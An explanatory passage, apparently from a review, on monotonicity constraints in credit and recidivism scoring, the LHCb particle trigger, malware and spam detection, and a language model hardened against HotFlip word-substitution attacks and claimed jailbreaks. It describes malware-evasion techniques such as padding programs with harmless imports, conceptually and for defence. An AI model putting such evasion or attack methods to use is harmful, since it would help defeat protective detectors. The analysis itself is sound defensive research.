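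The raw data show the same reversal. Defendants with two juvenile misdemeanours reoffended more often than those with two juvenile felonies, and the reoffending rate fell sharply between two and three misdemeanours. But few defendants have more than one such charge, so chance could easily produce both patterns. Chen and Zhang ran a simulation in which the true effects satisfied every constraint and each further offence added slightly less risk. With 10,000 cases per run, the observed averages still violated the pairwise constraint in 69% of runs.

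Chen and Zhang would keep some of their rules even if the data clearly contradicted them. They argue that a recent offence should count for more than an old one because people deserve a chance to improve. They also worry that someone who sees misdemeanours punished more heavily than felonies might commit the more serious crime. Few offenders seem likely to know the weights in a risk model, let alone act on them. The argument for forgiveness is stronger, but it is a moral one, so predictive accuracy can't settle it.

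A model can follow such rules and still make useless predictions. Chen and Zhang also predicted deaths within a year of lung cancer surgery, and required coughing up blood to count for at least as much as an ordinary cough. The constrained model met this requirement but identified none of the 16 patients in the test set who died and wrongly flagged eight who survived.

### When arrests measure policing

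A risk score that rises with prior arrests can treat people differently for the same conduct, even though giving the higher score to the person with the longer record sounds fair. This is because arrests depend on policing as well as offending. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit the same offences, and police make an arrest for 40% of offences in one and 20% in the other. Among people who have committed three offences each, 35% in the first neighbourhood have at least two arrests, compared with 10% in the second. If a judge detains everyone with two or more arrests, these people are more than three times as likely to be detained in the first neighbourhood as in the second.

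The rule is monotone, as is any score that never falls as arrests increase. For people with the same offences and otherwise identical records, heavier policing shifts the whole distribution of arrests upwards, so the average of any such score is at least as high in the more heavily policed neighbourhood. The constraint guarantees the direction of this bias, although an unconstrained model would very probably learn it too.

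Testing the model on court records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the recorded outcome has the same flaw. Suppose half of the people in each neighbourhood commit one further offence within two years. With the same arrest rates as before, 20% would be recorded as reoffending in the first neighbourhood and 10% in the second. A model that predicts 20% and 10% is perfectly calibrated against these records, but the true rate is 50% in both places. Adding neighbourhood as an unconstrained input would let the model correct for policing, but training on these records would push the scores further apart.

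The benchmark version of COMPAS uses convictions instead of arrests, which excludes arrests that never led to a conviction but still misses offences for which nobody was arrested. To measure the bias, an auditor would need information on offending that doesn't come from the police, such as surveys that ask people in both neighbourhoods what offences they have committed.

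## Selecting particle collisions at the LHCb experiment

The Lipschitz network in the benchmark tables comes from Nolte and colleagues, who designed it for the LHCb particle detector. LHCb is one of the four largest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the proton accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. LHCb physicists mainly study beauty particles, which contain a beauty quark and live for about 1.6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on average.

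The detector produces about 4 terabytes of data per second, but LHCb can store only about 10 gigabytes per second (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025, *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger*). Software called the trigger therefore selects in real time which events to keep. An event is everything the detector records when two bunches of protons cross. The trigger's first stage runs on about 500 graphics processors and reduces 30 million events per second to about one million. The second stage reconstructs those events in full and keeps about 100,000 per second. The events the trigger rejects are "irreversibly lost" (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023, *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*).

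### Why an unusual particle looks like an error

A beauty particle typically flies about a centimetre before it decays, so the trigger checks for charged tracks that meet some distance from the collision. It also checks for high transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam), because beauty particles are heavy.

Extremely large distances and momenta are more common in the background, which includes unwanted particles and reconstruction errors, than among beauty particles. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) explain in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* that a particle can hit the detector's own material and create new particles far from the collision. The software also sometimes reconstructs a track that never existed. The simplest such track is a straight line, which corresponds to the highest possible momentum.

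An unconstrained network trained on simulated collisions learns this pattern and rejects the particles that decay farthest away. This raises the total number of beauty particles it keeps, but physicists often care more about the longest-lived ones. Some theories of dark matter also predict unknown particles that resemble beauty particles but live longer. Nobody can simulate every particle that might exist, so most training examples with extreme values are errors labelled as background, and few represent new particles. Kitouni and colleagues therefore require that the network's score never fall as displacement (distance from the collision point) or transverse momentum increases.

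Ordinary test results would hardly reveal the problem. Beauty particles live for 1.6 picoseconds on average, and only about one in 500 survives for 10 picoseconds. A network that rejected all of these long-lived particles would lose 0.2 percentage points of efficiency, the share of wanted particles that it keeps. It could more than offset this loss by using the freed storage to keep more of the shorter-lived beauty particles, and would then look like the better model.

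Physicists also want small errors in the inputs to have small effects. Detector parts shift, calibrations drift, and the simulated training data is never perfect. If the score changes steeply with an input, a slight miscalibration can move many particles across the threshold, and physicists have to correct for it in every later analysis.

### Adding a slope to a bounded network

The design starts with a network g that has a Lipschitz bound λ, a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its inputs:

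|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ(|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|).

The final score f is g plus λ times the sum of the constrained inputs. Suppose one constrained input rises by d and the others stay the same. Then

change in g ≥ −λd,

change in f = change in g + λd ≥ 0.

For an example with one input, let x be displacement on a convenient scale, and let λ = 1. Suppose background dominates the training data above x = 1, and that training therefore makes g rise up to x = 1 and fall beyond it, in both cases as steeply as the bound allows.

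| x | g(x) | λx | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The background can at most flatten the score. If the threshold is 1.5, particles at x = 3 and x = 10 both pass, even if the training data stops at 3.

The program enforces the bound by limiting the weights in each layer. With three layers and λ = 2, each layer may amplify a change by at most the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The program adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving each unit and scales them down if the sum exceeds 1.26.

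The activation function must not amplify changes either, but it shouldn't shrink them, because g often has to fall at the full rate to make f flat. ReLU units shrink changes wherever they are switched off, so the network instead uses GroupSort, which sorts the values in each group of units and passes them all on. Suppose λ = 1 and two units hold x/2 and −x/2. Sorting gives −|x|/2 and |x|/2, and the next layer can subtract the first from the second to get |x|. ReLU units with weights of the same size reach only |x|/2.

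Nolte and colleagues measure the distance between two cases by adding up the differences in each input, as in the formula above. If they used straight-line distance instead, with λ = 1, the squares of g's slopes could sum to at most 1, so g couldn't have a slope of −1 in two inputs at once. The score could then never be flat in both inputs, even though some monotone functions are.

The same bound limits the effect of calibration errors. The slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ in a constrained input, and between −λ and λ in a free one. With λ = 2, an error of 0.01 in a constrained input therefore changes the score by at most 0.04. LHCb chose bounds of 1.75 and 2.0 for the trigger's second stage. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues, 2023) describes these as small enough to prevent significant changes in the score when inputs vary within the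 detector's measurement precision.

### Tests on simulated collisions

Kitouni and colleagues compared their network with an unconstrained one of the same size and with 1,000 boosted trees from LightGBM, trained with its monotonicity option. When the only inputs were displacement and momentum, the unconstrained network's efficiency fell for long-lived particles. Both monotone models kept it nearly constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but their efficiency averaged over all lifetimes was a few percent lower. The average dropped because LHCb sets the threshold to fit the available storage, so keeping more extreme candidates leaves less room for typical ones.

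They also measured the loss in performance from the constraints on 24 kinds of beauty decay and 17 kinds of charm decay, and found it small. They argue that the true loss is probably negligible, because the comparison assumes that the simulated training data is perfect. That is plausible, but errors in the simulation could also make the loss look smaller than it is.

The trees were monotone too, but their boundary between accepted and rejected particles was jagged. This makes it harder to measure how many particles have each momentum. Suppose the trigger keeps 60% of particles just below a momentum of 5.2 and 75% of those just above it, and a physicist counts particles between 5 and 6. To correct the count, she has to know how many fall on each side of 5.2, which is part of what she is trying to measure. The network has a smooth boundary, and it ran four times as fast as the boosted trees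 that LHCb had planned to use.

The unconstrained network lacked both the weight limits and the added slope, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A later paper, *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), isolates the weight limits. It describes two small networks that identify muons and electrons, with a Lipschitz bound but no monotonicity constraint. In simulations of normal conditions, these networks performed identically to versions with practically no bound. When the researchers moved two muon detector stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the bounded network kept 83% of muons and the unbounded one 75%. When they made the energy deposits of electrons 30% wider, the bounded network kept 81% of electrons and the unbounded one 76%.

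The bound therefore didn't reduce performance under normal conditions, which suggests that the few percent lost in the earlier comparison came mostly from monotonicity, though the tasks differ. The bound helped only under severe distortions. Small distortions barely affected either version, and LHCb doesn't expect its muon stations to move by as much as 20 millimetres while taking data.

### In use since 2022

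Nolte and colleagues report that LHCb was using their network to select live collisions in 2022. The network was designed for the first stage of selection, where it judges pairs of tracks. Evans and colleagues report that by 2025, the two-track selection and a simpler one for single tracks produced most of that stage's output. In simulations of 2024 conditions, broad selections of this kind could keep 65% to 95% of beauty decays.

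Monotone Lipschitz networks also run in the second stage, where they replaced boosted trees. One network scores pairs of tracks and another scores triples. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes in the LHCb topological b trigger*, report that these networks provide the stage's largest sample of beauty events. In Delaney and colleagues' original design, the score had to rise with four of the nine inputs for pairs and seven of the 17 for triples. After 2024, LHCb dropped the requirement that the score for triples rise with the three tracks' total and combined transverse momentum, but kept the constraints on the smallest transverse momentum and smallest displacement among the tracks.

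The trigger as a whole has performed well. In a talk for the collaboration, *The upgraded LHCb trigger system*, vom Bruch (2025) said that both stages achieved their expected performance in 2024 and in many cases surpassed that of the previous data-taking period, which ended in 2018. LHCb (2025) reported collecting 11.8 inverse femtobarns of proton data (a measure of the number of collisions) in 2025, more than the 9 it collected from 2010 to 2018. But the experiment had also replaced its tracking detectors and raised its collision rate fivefold, so these results provide little evidence about the network. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) states that the second-stage network outperforms the earlier trees, which is more direct evidence but still compares two different kinds of model.

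Live data can't show how much the constraint helps, because LHCb records only the events that its trigger selects and can't run the discarded ones through an unconstrained network later. It therefore has to estimate the trigger's efficiency indirectly, for example from events it kept because of some other particle. These estimates, including those for 2025 in CERN's *LHCb Figures*, describe only the selection that actually ran.

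### What the guarantee covers

The proof holds for every possible input, including those from particles that no simulation contains. Accuracy on a test set doesn't provide this guarantee, because the test cases come from the same simulation as the training cases.

Nolte and colleagues illustrate the difference by training networks on noisy data from a rising curve, with a range of inputs left out. In that range, the predictions of ordinary networks turned downwards or behaved unpredictably, depending partly on the noise in the last few points. The monotone networks' predictions never fell, even when those points suggested a decline, though they could still be wrong about how fast the curve rises.

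Before inputs reach the network, LHCb's second stage also replaces any value more than five standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit. Even an unconstrained network would then give a constant score beyond the limit, but that score could be low. The monotonicity constraint ensures that the score is at least as high as the score for a less extreme value.

The guarantee doesn't apply if an unknown particle also differs from familiar ones in its free inputs. Delaney and colleagues tested the two-track network on a simulated beauty decay that was absent from the training data. Compared with an unconstrained network, it kept more of the particles that decayed far from the collision and about as many of the others. The fraction it kept still dropped at the greatest distances, where free inputs can look more like those of background. The test's measure of flight distance was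 itself one of the free inputs.

The same gap has caused problems in practice. The average number of visible collisions per bunch crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3 after the upgrade, so the software more often combines tracks from different collisions into a false particle that can seem to have flown a long way. Albrecht and colleagues found that this background leads the monotonic networks to penalize long lifetimes. This can happen because lifetime isn't an input, and a longer-lived particle differs from a shorter-lived one in several inputs at once, including some with no monotonicity constraint.

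They tried two penalties during training that discourage the score from depending on lifetime. Distance correlation penalizes any dependence, while moment decomposition, in the form they used, allows the steep rise at short lifetimes that the trigger needs to reject particles coming straight from the collision. The table shows the change in efficiency per picosecond of lifetime above 4 picoseconds, for one simulated beauty decay.

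| Training | Pairs of tracks (percentage points) | Triples of tracks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −2.5 ± 0.4 | −2.2 ± 0.3 |
| Distance correlation | −1.3 ± 0.5 | −0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Moment decomposition | −1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.7 ± 0.6 |

Both penalties reduced the decline by roughly half or more. Albrecht and colleagues prefer moment decomposition because it raised efficiency at long lifetimes, whereas distance correlation flattened the curve partly by lowering efficiency at intermediate ones. Dziurda, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural network decorrelation in the LHCb topological b trigger*, report that LHCb has implemented these techniques in its trigger. The networks thus combine a hard constraint on some inputs with a soft constraint on lifetime, which is not an input.

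## Malware detection when attackers can change the input

Malware authors design programs to get past detectors, a problem that LHCb's particle trigger doesn't have. A learned malware detector uses features of a program, such as the library functions it imports, and weighs those typical of malware against those typical of harmless software. An attacker can add enough harmless-looking material to outweigh the rest without changing the damage the program does. Security researchers use the term "evasion" for altering a harmful item so that a detector classifies it as harmless.

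Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed a monotonicity constraint as a defence in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Attackers can easily add unused material to a program, but removing the parts that do the damage is hard. If added features can only raise the malware score, attackers can't lower it by padding the program.

### Changes that are easy in only one direction

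Incer and colleagues assume that the attacker has a program the detector recognizes as malware, and wants to change it so that the detector misses it but it still works. The attacker knows the detector completely and can make any number of changes that take little effort and don't risk breaking the program. The defence aims to force the attacker into harder or riskier changes, not to make evasion impossible.

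They started from an earlier detector with 13 categories of features and worked out in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. A monotone model can safely use a feature that is hard to change, or easy to change in only one direction, because the designer can code it so that the easy change raises the score. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, which left eight of the 13 categories (one of them only in part) and about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

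| Property of the program | Cheap change | Feature in the monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Imported library functions | Import functions without using them | One feature per function |
| File operations | Open or write extra files | "At least 2", "at least 4", "at least 8" and so on |
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it | Absence of the signature |
| Packing (hiding the program's contents) | Start packing, or switch tools | Use of any packing tool |
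| Network addresses | Replace them | None |

The researchers had to rebuild several features. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packing tool, so an attacker could turn one off by switching tools. A single feature for all packing tools avoids this. A signature counts as trusted only if the company that issued it had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in the training data. The researchers also checked each company by hand.

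With the features coded this way, no number of easy changes can bring a score back below the threshold. This guarantee depends on the researchers' judgement of which changes are easy. They concede, for example, that a malware author could probably replace an imported function with another way of getting the same result, though perhaps not easily. The guarantee also depends on how the features are coded. In the paper's list of most-used features, some names end in "2_4" or "4_8", which look like ranges rather than minimums. If the detector used ranges, writing extra files could switch off one of these features and lower the score.

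### The cost in detection

The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Incer and colleagues counted a program as malware if at least four products flagged it. They trained constrained boosted trees at five dates, each time on 500,000 earlier scans, and tested them on the next 40,000.

On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless programs. An unrestricted detector with all the features caught 74.6% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The gap reflects both the constraint and the loss of half the features. They didn't train an unconstrained model on the smaller feature set, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

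Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often attackers use padding. If padding always works against the unrestricted detector, that detector catches less malware than the monotonic one once attackers pad more than 17% of the malware it would otherwise catch. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't estimate the real percentage.

The constraint doesn't help with malware that the detector already misses. A monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% by June 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The unrestricted detector also got worse, so both need regular retraining.

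Incer and colleagues also combined the two detectors, flagging a program if either one did. In a test on data from November 2013, the combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, almost as much as the unrestricted detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56%, and padding can't hide any of those programs. The other 17% could still evade detection. The monotone detector catches less in the combination than it would alone because the false positives from both detectors count toward the same limit, so each needs a stricter threshold.

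### Detectors under attack

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the model completely but can only add material to the input, and compared ordinary models with versions whose weights can't be negative.

| Detector | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, constrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
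| Neural network on raw program files | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Logistic regression on short byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The accuracy figures are for tests without an attacker. On the 2006 emails, the constraint raised the error rate from 3.5% to 17.4%, which would make the filter hard to use. In the malware detector, most of the extra errors were missed malware rather than false alarms. Fleshman and colleagues consider this preferable for antivirus products, whose makers try hard not to block legitimate software.

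In theory, no files should have evaded the constrained neural network, but some did. The network needs inputs of a fixed length, so the space after the end of each file is padded with a filler value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat the filler as slightly suspicious. Lengthening a file replaced some of the filler, which removed evidence against the file. The weights satisfied the constraint, but adding to a file did not always add to its features. Fixing the filler's contribution at zero would prevent this.

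Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, ran a much larger test on Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining each month on 400 newly labelled apps. Five simulated attackers added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. None evaded a monotone detector. The strongest attacker, who knew the model, succeeded at least 95% of the time against all but one of the other detectors.

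The table shows performance without an attacker. F1 combines the share of malware that the detector flags with the share of flagged apps that are malware. A perfect score is 100%.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

MalSets is Herzog and colleagues' own design. Linear models and ordinary networks add up the contributions of an app's features, so five harmless features worth −1 each can cancel malicious evidence worth 3. MalSets converts each feature into 200 numbers and, for each of the 200 positions, keeps only the largest value found among the app's features. The score is

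b + w₁m₁ + … + w₂₀₀m₂₀₀,

where m₁ to m₂₀₀ are these largest values, b is a constant, and none of the weights w is negative. A new feature can raise a maximum but can't lower it. The network that produces the 200 numbers therefore needs no constraint, which leaves the model more flexible than one with non-negative weights throughout. The weights do need it: when they could be negative, the strongest attacker evaded the detector 96.5% of the time.

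Monotonicity also limits how much malware a detector can catch. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one plus some others, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of the malware when a detector uses 10,000 selected features, but 3% when it uses every feature, as MalSets does.

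They also simulated an attacker who modifies every malicious app while the operator keeps retraining on the modified versions. The unconstrained version of MalSets then had an F1 of 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how persistent the attacker was, compared with 38.4% for the constrained version. The constraint raised F1 by two to eight points under constant attack but lowered it by almost ten points when there was no attack. With regular retraining, the constraint is worth using only if the operator expects a lot of evasion, probably much more than the 17% calculated above for a detector that padding always defeats.

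### Scoring a program while it runs

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky, applies the same constraint to a detector that monitors programs as they run. The detector scores a log of the program's actions, such as the files it changes, and each new line in the log can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An ordinary detector's score may go up and down several times during a run, so it is unclear when to stop the program.

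On complete logs, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.999998, compared with 0.9938 for the best monotone model. When the researchers instead used the highest score each program reached at any point, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.511, little better than guessing, while the monotone model's stayed the same. This comparison puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage because it was trained only on complete logs. But a detector that stops a program as soon as its score crosses a threshold does act on the highest score so far.

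The monotone score rises at particular lines of the log, so it also shows which actions raised suspicion. In one example, a program was encrypting a user's files one after another, and the score crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program at that point would have saved the remaining files.

### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft cited Incer and colleagues in a July 2019 post, *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad*, and wrote that it had added its first monotone models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus product in late 2018. By the time of the post it had three, each for different attack scenarios. One of them was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

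The monotone models detect less malware overall, so they run alongside ordinary ones. Microsoft's main example is malware with a valid digital signature, which attackers can sometimes get by impersonating a legitimate business. An ordinary model may treat the signature as a sign that the file is harmless, but the monotone models ignore it. Incer and colleagues did count signatures as evidence that a file was harmless, but only signatures from well-known companies.

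These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the blocked malware had been padded. Any model that differs from the others will catch some malware they miss. Defender uses another model to combine the results of all its classifiers. Padding can still lower the ordinary models' scores, so the final verdict is guaranteed to resist padding only if a monotone model can block a file by itself, as in Incer and colleagues' combination. The post doesn't explain how the combining model handles disagreements between the monotone and ordinary models.

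Microsoft's product documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among Defender's cloud protections. The undated page mentions a 2023 evaluation, so the models remained in the product for at least several years. It gives no newer figures for them.

### Why the features decide the outcome

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the argument in general terms. P ≤ P′ means that the attacker can turn program P into program P′. The function φ turns a program into features, and the classifier f turns those features into a score. A detector is robust if none of the attacker's changes can switch its verdict on a program from "malicious" to "harmless".

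Their first proposition is that a detector is robust if f and φ are both monotone. For φ, this means that φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever P ≤ P′.

The second proposition is that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. Take the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious. Because the detector is robust, the attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, so the feature is monotone, and so is a classifier that returns it. (The published proof uses the detector's score instead, which doesn't quite follow from the definition, because a robust detector's score may fall as long as it stays above the threshold.) The proposition shows that suitable features exist for any robust detector, but it doesn't help find them, because this construction needs a robust detector to start with.

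Gimenez and colleagues therefore train a model to find such features from examples of modified malware. If an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so neither count is safe by itself, but their sum stays the same. The first layer of their model, ERDALT, forms weighted sums of the features, and a training penalty favours sums that no known change can lower. A monotone network then classifies the program. Incer and colleagues had done something similar by hand, merging two ways of importing the same function into one feature.

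To test robustness, the researchers ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had correctly identified. The last column shows the share that stayed detected through all eight. The paper's results make sense only under this reading, although it defines robustness the opposite way. The standard features come from EMBER, a widely used set of thousands of features. The hand-picked set contains 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce.

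| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Standard | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Standard | Learned layer, no constraint | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Standard | Learned layer and monotone network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Hand-picked | Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| Hand-picked | Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% |

On the standard features, the constraint alone made the network easier to evade, by 21 of 200 programs, which is more than chance would usually produce. For boosted trees, the constraint lowered the figure from 75.0% to 73.5%, a difference of three programs that could easily be chance. The constraint did not improve robustness in either case.

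Some standard features can fall in value when an attacker adds material to a file. For example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 readable characters in a file are of a suspicious kind, a share of 10%. If the attacker adds 1,000 ordinary characters, the share falls to 5%, although all 100 suspicious characters are still there. A score that rises with this share will fall without violating its monotonicity constraint, while a score based on the number of suspicious characters would not fall.

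With the hand-picked features, even the ordinary network resisted every attack, and it had a much higher AUC than the monotone one. An ordinary random forest had a still higher AUC, 94.6%, and resisted the attacks in 98.5% of cases. Gimenez and colleagues consider this the best compromise. The monotone network's AUC of 69.0% may be so low because large harmless programs also have many sections and imported functions, and the constraint prevents these features from lowering a program's malware score.

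In these tests, the choice of features provided nearly all the protection. The constraint adds a guarantee, which the ordinary network lacks, against attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they use only the changes that the designers considered. The attacks that the ordinary network resisted were limited to a minute each. ERDALT's protection is also incomplete, because it learned from only 1,033 examples of modified malware and may not handle other kinds of change. In *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (Help Net Security, 2025), Aditya Sood, a security executive at the networking company Aryaka, says that ERDALT should be one layer of defence among several.

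### When predictability helps the person being scored

Monotonicity protects a model from exploitation only if the changes that are easy for an attacker to make can't move the score in the attacker's favour. The direction of a constraint should therefore depend on how easy each change is, as well as on the patterns in the data.

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used market prices to choose the directions of monotonicity constraints for a detector of spam accounts on Twitter. On an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. The team therefore required the spam score never to fall as the name gets longer. A spammer can't lower the score by switching to a longer, cheaper name, and a shorter name that might lower it costs more. Accounts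 with more followers also cost more, so the team required the score never to rise with the number of followers.

These and similar constraints lowered the detection rate of boosted trees only from 87.0% to 86.7% and raised false positives from 2.3% to 2.7%. Performance fell much less than it did for malware, perhaps because the detector kept all 15 of its features and only six were constrained.

Attackers can easily raise or lower some features, such as the number of tweets an account posts, so no monotonicity constraint can protect them. Chen and colleagues instead limit these features' influence with a rule they call stability, which requires that if two accounts differ only in one such feature, their scores differ by at most a fixed amount. A detector that satisfied this rule, monotonicity and three other properties caught 81.6% of spam accounts.

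Monotonicity doesn't protect a detector if attackers can remove incriminating features. In tests on malicious PDF files, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers resisted insertions best, but models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions held up better against attackers who could do either. Herzog and colleagues warn that monotonicity doesn't prevent attackers from tampering with the training data, and Incer and colleagues exclude such tampering from their threat model.

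In lending, a change that is easy to make can also help the applicant. She may be able to overstate her income on a form easily, and a monotonicity constraint on income guarantees that this will never lower her score. The refused applicant in the earlier credit example earned $32,000 and would have passed with $37,000. If the lender explains the refusal by giving her that figure, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be sufficient, it also tells her what to claim next time. An unconstrained model whose score dips as income rises could occasionally catch a false claim, but it would also penalize honest applicants with the same income.

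The lender only needs to guard against changes that raise an applicant's score without reducing the risk. If she starts paying her bills on time, her score should rise because she has become a safer borrower. The lender can make misleading changes harder, for instance by checking payslips. If it can't check, it could apply the stability rule and cap the effect of stated income. With a cap of three points, neither a false claim about income nor a real raise could lift an applicant from 296 to the 300 she needs.

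## Applying monotonicity to language models and safety certificates

People can mostly agree on which way each input of a credit model or a spam detector, such as income or number of followers, should move the score. Replacing a word with a more general one has no such predictable effect. "A dog barked" implies "an animal barked", but "no dog barked" doesn't imply "no animal barked"; the second implies the first. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, treat the direction of implication as a property of the context around a word. Nobody can therefore decide in advance that a more general word always strengthens a conclusion.

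### Constraining part of a language model

Some prompts can be ordered by strength or strictness. A warning about severe side effects is stronger than one about side effects, and a request with an added safety instruction is stricter than the same request without it. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) aim to make a language model's internal representations preserve such orderings, so that later processing can't cancel added evidence or restrictions.

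A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer then transforms each token's numbers separately. Residual connections add a sublayer's input to its output, and normalization rescales the numbers to a standard size. Cooper and colleagues apply the monotonicity constraint only to the feed-forward sublayers. They leave attention unconstrained so that it can handle words such as "not", which reverse meaning.

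Let h be a token's list of numbers. A fixed matrix A turns it into scores Ah along what the researchers call semantic axes. The new sublayer computes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a small network with non-negative weights and A⁺ converts its output back into the model's own numbers. If s stands for the scores going in, the scores coming out are s + g(s). When some scores rise and none fall, no outgoing score can fall either.

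The rest of the model doesn't preserve this order. Suppose normalization divides two scores, 3 and 4, by their overall size, √(3² + 4²) = 5, to give 0.6 and 0.8. If the first score rises to 7.5, the size becomes 8.5 and the results are 0.88 and 0.47. The second result has dropped although neither score went down. Attention can also turn an increase into a decrease. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't make the whole transformer monotone.

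An auditor therefore doesn't get a statement such as "adding a safety instruction never makes the answer more permissive". The axes might have helped a little, but the researchers don't name the ones in the model they tested or say how many it had. They suggest deriving axes from simple classifiers trained on ordered pairs of prompts.

A monotonicity guarantee can hold even when a model's internal values are hard to interpret, as long as the constraint covers every step between a named input and the output. Deep lattice networks are one example. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes another, a credit model that learns its own summaries of a borrower's history, such as running averages and lowest values so far.

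### Fewer successful attacks, for uncertain reasons

Cooper and colleagues tested their design on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, roughly 40% of which are in the sublayers they replaced. They trained a constrained and an ordinary version on about 150,000 summarization examples, starting both from the same pretrained model. The new sublayers did almost nothing at first, so the constrained version started with a much higher loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words of a reference summary. Its loss fell from 4.97 to 2.54, while the ordinary version's fell from 2.94 to 2.21.

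The main attack, HotFlip, uses gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the numbers representing each token. It replaces the five most influential tokens in an article with tokens expected to raise the loss most. In the results below, an attack succeeds if the loss rises by more than 10%. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches the reference summary.

| Model | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSUM | Successful attacks |
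|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 13.3 | 69% |
| Further trained, ordinary | 25.0 | 13.3 | 63% |
| Further trained, monotone | 24.2 | 12.9 | 19% |

The drop from 63% to 19% is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 articles. The loss in quality is small and, with 200 articles per dataset, could be noise. But the paper's headline figure is the drop from 69% to 19%, which compares the monotone model with the original one. In that comparison, ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail falls by 2.4 points instead of 0.8.

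It is less clear that monotonicity caused the improvement, because the ordinary version kept its original sublayers while the monotone version got new ones that work only through the chosen axes. A fair control would use the same new sublayers but allow weights of either sign. Without that control, the experiment can't support the researchers' claim that they isolated monotonicity as a causal factor.

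Their theoretical explanation also depends on units in g leveling off at high values, which shrinks the gradients that HotFlip relies on. But units can level off in an unconstrained network too, and ReLU units in a monotone network keep rising.

Weaker gradients may also make damaging word changes harder to find without eliminating them. One could test this by giving the monotone model the altered articles that fooled the ordinary one, or by searching for damaging words without gradients. The paper reports neither test for HotFlip. Its second attack, a fixed phrase placed before every article, raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, so it provides little evidence about their robustness.

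The protection that monotone malware detectors offer against padding doesn't extend to HotFlip attacks on language models, because these attacks replace words, which can raise some internal scores and lower others.

Cooper and colleagues also claim better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They report no jailbreak test, and T5-small was not trained to refuse requests. They acknowledge that they tested only one small model and offer no formal robustness guarantee. They repeated the attack with different random seeds, but on the same trained models. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

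### Proving that a system stays safe

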